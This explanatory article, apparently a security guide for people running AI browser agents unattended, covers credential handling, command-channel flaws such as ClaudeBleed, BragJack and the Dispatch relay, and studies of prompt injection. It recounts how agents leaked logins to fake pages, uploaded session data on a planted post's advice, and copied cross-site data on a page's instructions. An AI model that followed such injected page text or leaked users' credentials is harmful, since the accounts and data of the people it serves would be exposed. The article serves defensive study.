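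An everyday browser may also contain an unlocked password manager, which gives the agent access to far more than the open sessions. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that researchers at the security company Zenity used a manipulated calendar invitation to make the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser take over a full 1Password account, whose vault the user had already unlocked in that browser. According to Zenity, Perplexity fixed the problem before the researchers published, and 1Password attributed it to Perplexity's browser. Some of the two companies' fixes were optional settings, so users who kept the defaults were still exposed at the time of The Decoder's report. Other AI browsers have had related problems. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got all six tools it tested to leak data.

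Anthropic and OpenClaw recommend giving the agent a separate browser profile, which is free and takes a few minutes to set up. However, if the two profiles use the same sync account, the browser can copy saved passwords from the user's everyday profile to the agent's. OpenClaw therefore advises turning off sync and password managers in the agent's profile where possible.

OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to sites until 25 August 2026. Now, when the agent reaches a login page, a second model checks the page for signs of phishing, and then the user is shown a sign-in form and can inspect the address. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the username and password go directly to the remote browser, the model doesn't receive them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. The session remains for later tasks. The task pauses while the user signs in, as MacStories' *Hands-On with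 ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes, so it is better to do the first login before leaving. By default the agent also asks before it opens a new site, and it asks the user to confirm each booking or payment, so the user will have to respond to those requests even when away.

A password manager can supply a login without giving the model the secret. The 1Password integration for Claude, which launched on 16 July 2026 according to MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026), works as follows:

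1. Claude reaches a login page and sends 1Password a request that describes the site and the reason.
2. The 1Password app shows the request to the user, who can approve it, choose a different login or refuse. The user confirms with a fingerprint or another biometric check.
3. The app sends the login in encrypted form to 1Password's browser extension, which fills it in only if the page matches a website saved with that login.
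4. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills and submits the form.
5. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude resumes.

Claude receives the login's name, username and saved websites. 1Password's extension also hides its own buttons and suggestions on any tab that an agent controls, so the agent can't use them to reach the rest of the vault. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the integration as a macOS beta that supports logins and one-time codes but not credit cards. *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that 1Password has since extended the idea to other AI companies as 1Password for Agents.

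This arrangement is poorly suited to overnight runs. 1Password requires a new approval for every agent session, and its extension discards an approved login when the task ends, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at the latest. A login approved at 11 p.m. for an immediate run is therefore gone by 8 a.m. A run scheduled for 3 a.m. is a new session, so it stops at the first login page. Because the approval prompt appears in the desktop app, a user who is out with only a phone probably can't respond to it.

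Google instead lets the user allow Gemini to sign in to particular sites automatically through its password manager, and later remove a site from the list. This should let an agent get past an expired login without anyone's help, unless the site also requires a code. But the permission continues to apply even if the user forgets about it. That risk seems acceptable for a supplier's invoice page but not for email.

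None of these products controls what happens after the agent signs in. 1Password states that its guarantees cover the credentials, not the agent's behavior in the account. Hiding the password prevents someone from reusing it elsewhere, but an agent that misreads an instruction can still cancel an order in the account.

Users who sign in themselves need no special software and keep control of each login. For the invoice errand, the user could sign in to all 20 supplier sites just before leaving and ask the agent to start with the ones that log people out soonest. Sites that require a code at every login are better left for a run when the user is awake.

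### Giving the passwords to a separate agent

Another idea is to split the work between several agents and let only one of them use the saved passwords. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested this with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, running each both as a single agent and as a team. In the team, only a credential manager agent had access to the user's saved logins, and the other agents had to request them from it.

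In a test by Malla and Siby, the user asked the agent to answer an email and visit a link in it. The link led to a page that imitated Amazon's sign-in page at a different web address. In 241 of 288 runs (84%), the attacker received the full Amazon login. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 leaked it in at least 96% of runs, with little difference between a single agent and a team. GPT-5.4 was the only model that often resisted, leaking the login in 11% of runs as a single agent and in 69% as part of a team.

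Malla and Siby explain this by the information each agent in the team had. The shopping agent requested the Amazon login because the page looked like Amazon. The credential manager received the request from another agent and supplied the login without checking the page's address. The original email might have raised suspicion, but it was lost as successive agents summarized the task. Additional security instructions reduced GPT-5.4's leak rate in the team from 92% to 58% but made almost no difference to the Claude models. The agents also hardly ever warned the user. In three of the five runs where an agent noticed the mismatch between page and address, it still submitted the login.

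These rates don't apply directly to current products because the models are older, the user's request sent the agent to the fake page every time, and the test software let the agent read saved passwords in plain text. But the study suggests that the separation offers little protection if the agent with the passwords relies on its own judgment to decide when to use them. A password manager that compares the page's address with the saved one would not have filled in the Amazon login, regardless of the other agents' output. Malla and Siby also call for controls that don't depend on the model's reasoning.

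Such a check doesn't protect a session that is already open. In a second test, the agent met an error at a shop's checkout and found a planted forum post with a false remedy, which was to upload the shop's session data to the attacker. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 32% of runs and the other models in 61% to 64%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 6% as a single agent to 58% as a team of agents, while GPT-5.2's fell from 75% to 47%. A user therefore can't assume that a product with several specialized agents is either safer or less safe with logins.

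### The logins for a weekly grocery order

Suppose a user wants an agent to order about 30 regular items from a supermarket every Thursday evening, for under 100 euros, with delivery on Saturday morning. The agent needs one login, for the supermarket account.

The agent doesn't need the user's other accounts for this task. The user can put the shopping list and "Saturday between 9 and 12" in the task description, so the agent doesn't need their notes app or calendar. The supermarket's order page shows whether the order went through, so the agent doesn't need the confirmation email. The user should also leave the agent's profile signed out of their Google account, because signing in would give the agent access to Gmail and might also give it saved passwords.

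A supermarket account with a saved card also lets the agent spend money. The safest choice is for the user to remove the card, let the agent fill the basket and choose a delivery slot, and then pay from their phone, though the supermarket may release the slot if they take too long. Someone who wants the agent to complete the order could save a prepaid card with 100 euros on it, so that a bad order costs at most that amount. The bank may still ask the user to confirm the payment on their phone.

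The agent can also read the user's home address, phone number and past orders in the account. The user can delete old addresses and should choose a password they use nowhere else. Password reset emails should go to the user's everyday inbox, which the agent can't open.

A separate profile is enough for this errand. The user signs in on Thursday before the order starts, when they are around to enter a code if the supermarket sends one. Staying signed in for the following week may save a step, but it also gives any other task that uses the profile access to the account. If the account has a saved card, it is better to sign out after each order. Otherwise, staying signed in is reasonable, since the worst likely result is a basket with the wrong items.

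## Securing the connection that carries commands to the agent

Signing the agent's browser out of unneeded accounts limits what the agent can reach, but the user also has to control who can send it commands. The agent's software checks where a message comes from, such as a signed-in account, a paired device or a trusted web page, but can't identify the person using that source. Anyone who controls the source can give commands that the agent accepts as the user's. This differs from prompt injection, where the instructions are in the pages the agent reads.

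Commands reach current agents in three main ways, and some products combine them.

| Route | What the user has to trust | What a stolen, unlocked phone allows | What a stolen account or key allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's relay between phone and desktop | The provider, and every device and browser signed in to the account | Giving the agent tasks and approving them | The same, from any computer |
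| A gateway the user hosts | The host computer, its network settings, and every paired device and linked chat account | Commanding the agent until the user unpairs the phone | Commanding the agent, if the thief can reach the gateway |
| A browser extension that accepts messages from other software | The provider's website, and every other extension that can change it | Nothing directly, unless the product also takes tasks from the phone | Commands to the browser, if the provider links the account to it |

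### A relay between the phone and the desktop

With a relay, the phone and the desktop both connect to the provider, which passes messages between them. Anthropic's Dispatch works this way, and setting it up mostly means signing in to the same account on both devices. Anthropic warns that the phone then gives access to everything Claude can use on the desktop. Someone who steals the phone while it is unlocked gets the same access and can read about earlier tasks in the conversation. They could also approve the actions they tell Claude to take, because Claude's requests for consent go to the phone.

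An attacker may be able to send commands without the phone. Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* on 4 November 2026 that Dispatch also accepted commands from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, Anthropic's website. A browser extension that could control that site could therefore command Claude on the desktop as if it were the user, and could answer the requests for consent. Weizman works for Forever Security, a company that sells protection against this kind of risk. In the company's test, Claude installed a software package that opened the Calculator app. An attacker could have used the same method to steal files or install a backdoor, within the limits of Claude's permissions on the computer.

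The browser and the Claude app were on the same computer in that test. The researchers say an extension could also reach a different computer signed in to the same Claude account, but they have not demonstrated this. If they are right, a malicious extension on someone's home computer could command Claude on their work laptop. The company says it has seen personal Claude accounts with Dispatch turned on at its customers' workplaces.

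Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. In October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. In early November the flaw could still be exploited. Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing subscribers could keep using it "for now".

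Retiring Dispatch may not solve the problem. Weizman argues that a signed-in web session doesn't prove that the user authorized a command on their computer, and says that the same attack is possible through Cowork sessions and Claude Code Remote Control, which lets users steer Anthropic's coding agent from another device. The argument is plausible because both products are designed to accept commands from the web. But Forever Security has not published a test of either, so it is unclear how much an attacker could do through them.

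### A gateway the user hosts

Because OpenClaw users host the gateway themselves, they decide which phones and chat accounts can send commands. But if someone steals a paired phone, no company can lock it out, so the user has to remove it at the gateway. If the agent receives commands through Slack or WhatsApp, someone who takes over the user's account there can message the agent as the user.

OpenClaw has had many flaws in the code that controls permissions. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). In some cases a restriction was lost as a request passed through several steps. In others, OpenClaw checked permission for one resource and then acted on another. The auditors concluded that an agent must keep checking permissions during a long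 task, so that revoking someone's access takes effect immediately. OpenClaw's developers fixed all the flaws that needed action.

The audit didn't find every flaw. On 26 September, five days after OpenClaw's announcement, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity one, a missing authorization check in OpenClaw's Slack component. Without such a check, the software may carry out requests from people who aren't allowed to make them. Anyone who commands OpenClaw through Slack should disconnect it from Slack until they confirm that their version contains a fix.

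The software around a gateway can also make it vulnerable. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's tool for setting up OpenClaw agents. Researchers at the security company Cyera found that a malicious website could reach the model server on the user's own computer and plant instructions in the agent. These instructions would carry over between conversations, and neither the user nor the agent would see them. According to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), Nvidia had fixed the macOS and Linux versions by late August but not the Windows version. The update fixes the flaw but may not remove instructions already planted, so anyone who used an affected version should also replace the model with a fresh copy.

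Some people expose gateways to the internet without changing the default settings. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways online, 294 of which accepted the example administrator key. LiteLLM passes requests to AI models and doesn't control a browser, so the figure can't be applied to OpenClaw. But the same mistake with an OpenClaw gateway would let a stranger command the agent.

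OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, has a sandbox that runs untrusted code in a restricted area, but it is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). The release also lets several people share a session with one agent. This is convenient for teams, but every member can then give commands, so a theft from any of them could expose the agent.

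### Extensions that accept messages from other software

Claude in Chrome can receive messages from Anthropic's website, for example to start a demonstration for a new user. The extension therefore has to distinguish the user's requests from those made by other code running on the same site. In 2026, researchers found three ways it failed to do this.

The security company Koi reports in *ShadowPrompt* that any website could send the extension instructions as though the user had typed them, because the extension trusted every address under claude.ai, including one that hosted another company's code. Anthropic fixed the flaw.

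In late April, LayerX reported a second flaw, called ClaudeBleed, which let any other installed extension command Claude. LayerX used it to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email as the user, and copy source code from a private repository. Anthropic released an update on 6 May, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*, but LayerX found the fix incomplete.

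Anthropic's update limited outside requests to nine preset tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) relays the researchers' objection that the update restricted which tasks could be requested but not which software could request them. Manifold Security reported on 21 May that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks. Three of them read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. In the default approval mode, the user still has to approve the task. In "Act without asking" mode, which is tempting for unattended runs, the task starts without an approval request. Manifold rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode.

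Manifold also found that the extension's side panel could open with approvals already switched off. Outsiders couldn't trigger this directly, but another bug might let them.

The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that both weaknesses were still present in the July release, version 1.0.80. Anthropic had closed both reports. It said the first problem was already covered by the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It didn't treat the second as a vulnerability, because only the extension sets that option, for tasks the user has already asked it to run unattended. This fairly describes the option's normal use, but there is no protection if another flaw exposes the option.

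### BragJack and five browser assistants

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In September 2026, Forever Security published BragJack, a demonstration that one installed extension could take over AI assistants in five products. Each assistant has a component inside the browser that accepts commands from one trusted web page, and the extension could send commands through that page. The extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

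The consequences differed by product. In Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could direct the agent. In Chrome, where the target was Gemini Live, the extension couldn't direct the agent, but it could read files on the computer, take screenshots, and switch on the camera and microphone. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that the researchers considered Comet the worst case because the extension could both control the agent and read local files and the browsing history. In one demonstration, an agent summarized the user's emails and sent the summary out.

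All five companies paid the researchers, with amounts ranging from $600 from Anthropic to $7,000 each from Google and Perplexity. Google and Microsoft also released patches, and the two flaws in their products have public vulnerability records. For the other three products, the evidence is Forever Security's own account. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026), in a summary on 20 September, listed patches only from Google and Microsoft.

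### What updates fix and what they leave

| Flaw | Product | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| BragJack | Chrome | Fixed in January 2026, version 143.0.7499.192 |
| BragJack | Edge | Fixed on 2 July, version 150.0.4078.48 |
| BragJack | Comet, Opera Neon, Claude in Chrome | Bounties paid; no confirmed patch |
| ShadowPrompt | Claude in Chrome | Fixed in version 1.0.41 |
| ClaudeBleed | Claude in Chrome | Partly fixed in version 1.0.70 |
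| Manifold's findings | Claude in Chrome | Unpatched in version 1.0.80 on 14 July |
| ThisBash | Claude Dispatch | Unpatched in early November; retirement planned |
| Trail of Bits audit | OpenClaw | Fixed in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS |
| Slack authorization | OpenClaw | Published on 26 September; no confirmed patch |
| Model server access | NemoClaw | Fixed in version 0.0.35 on macOS and Linux; unpatched on Windows on 25 August |

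Borah (2026) wrote in September, in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, that ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed were both closed. But Borah names no version that completed the ClaudeBleed fix, and Anthropic had described the ClaudeBleed report as open. Users of Claude in Chrome should therefore assume another extension may still be able to start tasks.

Borah, who works for a company that sells AI security, points out that updates remove particular bugs but leave the agent with its authority to act in the user's accounts. Even when fully updated, a relay will still accept commands from someone who has signed in to the user's account, and a gateway will still accept them from a stolen phone that the user hasn't unpaired. The user can reduce this risk only by letting fewer people and devices command the agent, or by giving the agent less access.

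All the attacks on agents described here are researchers' demonstrations. Forever Security reports no criminal use of BragJack or the Dispatch flaw. But both require a malicious or compromised extension, and those are common. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, 2026) describes more than 19 Chrome and Edge extensions that stole saved logins. Another extension leaked the login tokens of nearly 31,000 users of the streaming site Twitch, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Twitch Browser Extension Leaks OAuth Tokens From Nearly 31,000 Users* (2026). Microsoft counted about 900,000 installs of malicious AI-assistant extensions, according to VPNCentral's *New “prompt poaching” attack steals AI chats through malicious browser extensions*.

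These extensions stole data rather than commanding agents, but their operators already had code running in people's browsers. Checking an extension only at installation is also not enough. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes a group that spent seven years publishing legitimate extensions and building a following before turning to attacks.

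### Checks before leaving

Most of these checks take a few minutes, and the user should do them before the first long run and again after adding a device or extension.

1. Review every phone, computer and browser signed in to the provider's account or paired with the gateway, and remove old ones. Keep a personal agent account off a work computer.
2. Remove extensions from the agent's browser profile unless the task needs them. An extension that can "read and change data on all websites" can also change the page that commands the agent. A separate profile helps here only if the provider's website isn't also open in an everyday profile full of extensions.
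3. Make sure a self-hosted gateway can't be reached from the open internet. If the phone needs to connect from outside, use a private network such as a VPN, and replace any default key.
4. Install updates for the browser, the extension, the desktop app and the gateway, then restart them. If a known flaw has no confirmed patch, turn that route off or keep manual approval on.
5. Set a strong screen lock on the phone, and hide the agent's messages from the lock screen.

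The user should also test cutting off the phone's access. Anthropic advises Dispatch users to know how to do this quickly, but its help article doesn't explain how. One test is to give the agent a harmless task that takes several minutes, use another device to sign the phone out or unpair it, and then try to send a new command from the phone, which should fail. The user should also check whether the first task is still running, because revoking a phone's access doesn't necessarily stop work it has already started.

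The test should not depend on the phone, because the phone may be the stolen device. If the provider sends sign-in codes to it, the user could be locked out of the account while the thief is still signed in. A recovery code kept somewhere else and a second device that can open the account or gateway would let the user back in.

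## Web pages that try to give the agent instructions

An attacker who can't get into the user's account or gateway may still reach the agent through prompt injection, by putting instructions for the agent in something it will read, such as a hotel review, an email or a shared document.

### Why a model can mistake a page for its user

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. If someone types "delete this file" into a spreadsheet cell, the spreadsheet just displays the words. A language model lacks this separation because it receives the user's request and the web page as a single stream of text, as The Hacker News (2026) explains in an article on AI browsers. The harness can mark where a page begins and ends, but the model receives those marks as text too. Developers train models to follow the user and treat the page as untrusted, which makes mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out.

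The agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because ordinary web tasks require following some of them. A booking form may require dates in a certain format, or a supplier's site may have a notice that invoices have moved to another menu. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's task, and an attacker will try to write instructions that appear to serve it.

Injected text does serious harm only if the agent reads content that strangers can write and can take an action with serious consequences. Kim and colleagues treat both conditions, and the sensitivity of the data the agent can reach, as matters of degree. When the agent can reach private data, more of its actions can do serious harm. For example, posting a comment is usually harmless unless the comment contains the user's home address.

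An agent that compares hotels in a signed-out browser meets the first condition but barely meets the second. It may read hundreds of strangers' reviews, but the likely worst result is a bad recommendation. An email account meets both conditions, since anyone can send the user a message and the agent can forward the rest of the inbox. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a message disguised as a vendor's inquiry that makes the agent forward confidential emails before it drafts the replies the user wanted.

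A long run adds to the risk because a malicious page's instructions can stay in the context after the agent leaves the page, and the record of where they came from can be lost. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that divides its work between several models. One model sometimes summarized a malicious page's instruction into the plan, and another then treated the plan as trusted. Compaction could have the same effect if the summary keeps an instruction but omits that it came from a web page.

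The University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab found that text planted in an agent's memory files could be used to attack later sessions as well as the current one. A page the agent reads on Monday could therefore make a scheduled task go wrong on Thursday.

### How an agent can carry data between sites

Browser makers dealt with a related problem long before AI agents. A web page can run small programs, called scripts, in the visitor's browser, and without protection a malicious script could read the visitor's bank page in another tab. Browsers prevent this with the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading another origin's data. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port number.

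The same-origin policy restricts a page's scripts, but it doesn't stop a user from copying an account number from a bank's page and pasting it into a form on another site. Nor does it stop an agent from moving data in much the same way, by reading one page and typing into another. A malicious page that can instruct the agent can therefore get data that the policy would have kept from the page's own scripts.

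In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven AI browsers and browser assistants for this weakness (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built harmless test sites and asked each assistant to summarize pages, compare tabs and type text. Some pages contained frames, areas that display content from another site, such as an advertisement.

| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Followed the test page's instructions |
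|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

With Atlas, the researchers used a page to steal data from a frame inside it, and a frame to steal data from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because a malicious advertisement could steal data from the site that displays it. The first is limited because sites generally don't show private data in frames on other sites.

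Chrome, Claude and Comet gave their agents the access needed for such a theft, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them. They didn't try to develop a sophisticated one, so a "no" in the last column means only that a simple attempt failed. The test also favored the attacker, since the researchers' own request told the agent to do what the page said. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete injection attack.

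The study's main point is that in a design where an agent can read and write across sites, the separation between those sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now, while Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution on their website, particularly with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own scripts in a page. The products have changed since then.

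*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak data in this way. In each run, the agent first worked on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account, then visited a second page where the attacker had planted instructions to reveal that information. The researchers used imitations of real sites and counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

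Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%). Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs (61%) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 (67%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs when the destination was an imitation of Google Forms, but in only 12 of 30 when it was an imitation of GitHub. The attacker controlled the whole form, but only a post or comment on the GitHub page. A form is also a natural place for an agent to enter data.

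These rates apply to an agent that has just read private data and then encounters an attack aimed at that data, not to ordinary browsing. When Wang and colleagues removed the injected text, agents that visited the two pages in turn leaked nothing. A determined attacker could achieve higher rates. When the researchers used software to refine the injected text on three older or open-source agents, the rate in one setting doubled from 42% to 84%.

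Private data can also leak without an attacker. When the user asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to summarize a page into a text box, and the page contained a frame from another site, BrowserOS copied the frame's private data into the box in every run.

To stop the leaks, Wang and colleagues label each piece of data with its origin. The labels follow the data through the model's output, and the browser asks the user before the agent writes the data to a different origin. This reduced the leaks in BrowserOS to zero and increased the running time by 2% to 6%. However, many errands involve moving data between sites, such as copying hotel prices into an online spreadsheet, and an unattended run would stop there for the user's consent. The method would suit such runs better if users could approve particular pairs of sites in advance.

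Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) also urges developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Google's partial version in Chrome, Agent Origin Sets, is meant to limit the agent to sites related to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence the decision.

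### Tests of complete agents

LayerX's BioShocking test shows how such defenses can fail. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a malicious page presented the task as a game with its own rules. All six products tested (Atlas, Comet, the Claude extension and three smaller ones) then copied login credentials from the user's code repository and sent them to the attacker. None of the products flagged this as a violation of their rules. The credentials were in a harmless test file.

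LayerX said in June that OpenAI had fixed the problem and that Anthropic's attempted fix had failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies didn't respond. The demonstration doesn't provide a success rate, since it doesn't show how many attempts failed. But the same approach worked on products from six companies, so the weakness is probably not a bug in one company's code.

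Wu and colleagues measured how often agents resisted injection attacks, using 158 tasks, six harnesses and seven models. An agent that can't operate a page may look secure because it fails at the attacker's task too. To correct for this, the researchers paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task and counted the attack as resisted only if the agent could do the harmless version.

The harness, which is the software around the model, affected the success rate of injections more than the choice of model did. The rate ranged from 8% in Skyvern 1.0 to 49% in SeeAct, but only from 28% to 38% across models. More capable harnesses weren't necessarily safer. Across all types of attack, Skyvern 2.0 could do 85% of the tasks but resisted only 58% of the attacks, while Agent-E could do 61% and resisted 80%.

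A model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still follow harmful instructions on a web page. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3% of the malicious requests that came from the user, but 36% of those injected into web pages. The models in this part of the study are older than today's best, so the differences between harnesses are more useful than the rates.

Wu and colleagues also changed parts of the harnesses to find out which defenses worked, using GPT-4o and 100 web attacks, some of which relied on deceptive page design instead of injected text:

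- Reminding the planning model of the user's goal helped considerably. Without the reminder, the share of attacks that Skyvern 1.0 stopped during planning fell from 71% to 54%.
- In Agent-E, the planning model normally received only another model's plan. When the researchers also gave it the user's original request, the share stopped during planning rose from 19% to 44%.
- Filtering irrelevant parts of the page made a smaller difference. When the researchers relaxed Agent-E's filter, the share it stopped while reading the page fell from 57% to 51%.

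The harnesses stopped less than 5% of the attacks that had already become a series of clicks, because each click looked ordinary by itself. None of the six harnesses had a safety check designed for that stage.

A page can mislead an agent without containing any suspicious text, so looking for such text isn't enough. Some tests added no attack text, only a field that didn't belong, such as a credit card number on a course registration form. The agent SeeAct failed on 50% of these tasks, about the same as with explicit attack text. Obvious attack phrases can even help the agent, because safety training has taught models to recognize them.

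In one failure especially relevant to long runs, Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number. It refused to enter the number at first, but it didn't recognize that the form had gone through and kept resubmitting it. After several repetitions, it treated the card number as necessary and entered it, although it was still under instructions not to give out sensitive information. A limit on retries would reduce this risk.

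### What Anthropic's falling rates measure

Anthropic has published success rates for prompt injection attacks on its browser agent since it first offered a preview. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, reports the first figures, from 123 test cases. When Claude worked autonomously, 23.6% of attacks succeeded, and 11.2% succeeded after Anthropic added safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

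Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports that no attack in its earlier test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without extra safeguards. Because the test could no longer distinguish between new models, Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers.

| Date | Attacks | Model and safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
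| August 2025 | 123 test cases | Preview, autonomous, no safeguards | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | Preview, autonomous, with safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 with safeguards | About 1% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professionals | Opus 4.5, no extra safeguards | 17.6% |
| August 2026 | The same | Opus 4.5 with probes | 16.7% |
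| August 2026 | The same | Opus 5, no extra safeguards | 3.8% |
| August 2026 | The same | Fable 5 with probes and action check | 0.3% |
| August 2026 | The same | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5 with probes and action check | 0% |

This table lists Opus 4.5 with safeguards at both about 1% and 16.7%. Stronger attacks in the later test probably explain most of the difference, though Anthropic also changed its scoring and the model's thinking settings. The fall from 23.6% to 0.3% therefore spans different tests and could understate or overstate the real improvement. The August 2026 rows are easier to compare because they use the same set of attacks. In those rows, the rate fell from 16.7% for Opus 4.5 with probes to 0.3% for Fable 5 with all safeguards.

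The defenses also changed. Anthropic trains its models on a library of attacks and adds any new attack that succeeds. Probes scan page content before the model acts on it and warn the model about suspected injections. They made little difference to Opus 4.5, though Anthropic has since improved them. The newest defense, the software check in Claude's automatic mode, compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks actions that don't match. Users can't count on the 0.3% rate in modes without this check.

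The rates count only attacks that reached the model. Anthropic found that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios. A limited number of attacks can miss a rare failure, so even a rate of zero doesn't rule one out. The August tests don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later.

Other companies describe the risk in similar terms. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, OpenAI has acknowledged that perfect protection within the model is impossible. Gavish (2026), of Google, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on." The rates companies report are hard to compare because each company can choose its own attacks, so outside tests are more useful for comparing them.

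In Wu and colleagues' test, injections succeeded 14% of the time against Google's Gemini Computer Use and 17% against Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. With 158 tasks, that gap is too small to rank them. Both ran on smaller models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The closest equivalent figures for Perplexity's Comet are the 61% and 67% leak rates in Wang and colleagues' test. That test was harsher, so the rates don't show that Comet is four times as vulnerable as Gemini.

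### What a small rate means over many attempts

If each hostile attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. At Fable 5's rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 26% over 100 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
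| 11.2% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that resists an attack once will probably resist an identical copy, so 100 copies of the same text are less likely to succeed than the table suggests. But an attacker who learns from failures and changes the text could have a higher chance of success than the table shows. Attempts within one run can also build on each other, as they did when Skyvern eventually entered the card number.

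The figures in the table are for attempted attacks rather than pages opened. An agent that opens 1,000 pages in a week may encounter no attacks, so the user's risk depends heavily on how common injections are.

### How often agents meet injected text

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. They found injections on 9,676 of the about 1.2 billion pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, or roughly one page in 124,000. Most of the injections were unrelated to stealing from users, and some had more than one purpose.

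| Purpose | Injections | Possible effect on an errand |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly with nonsense output | 8,894 | A garbled or unfinished result |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | The agent leaves out information from the page |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | The site identifies the agent and may block it |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Hard to predict |
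| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | A biased comparison |
| Stealing data or secret instructions | 13 | Loss of private information |

For the hotel comparison, then, a biased recommendation is a more realistic worry than theft. The injected text may have no effect. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code, so an agent that works only from screenshots wouldn't receive them. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models. The models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates were for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Preserving the page's structure made them less likely to comply.

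Attackers also reuse the same wording. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so training a model to resist those templates would stop most of the injections currently on the web.

An agent that opens 300 pages every night opens about 110,000 a year. If those pages were a random sample of the archive, slightly less than one a year, on average, would contain an injection. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of succeeding, the chance of a successful attack would be about 0.25% per year, and most successes would be pranks or nuisances. This explains how an agent can fail many laboratory tests and still complete thousands of ordinary runs without an incident.

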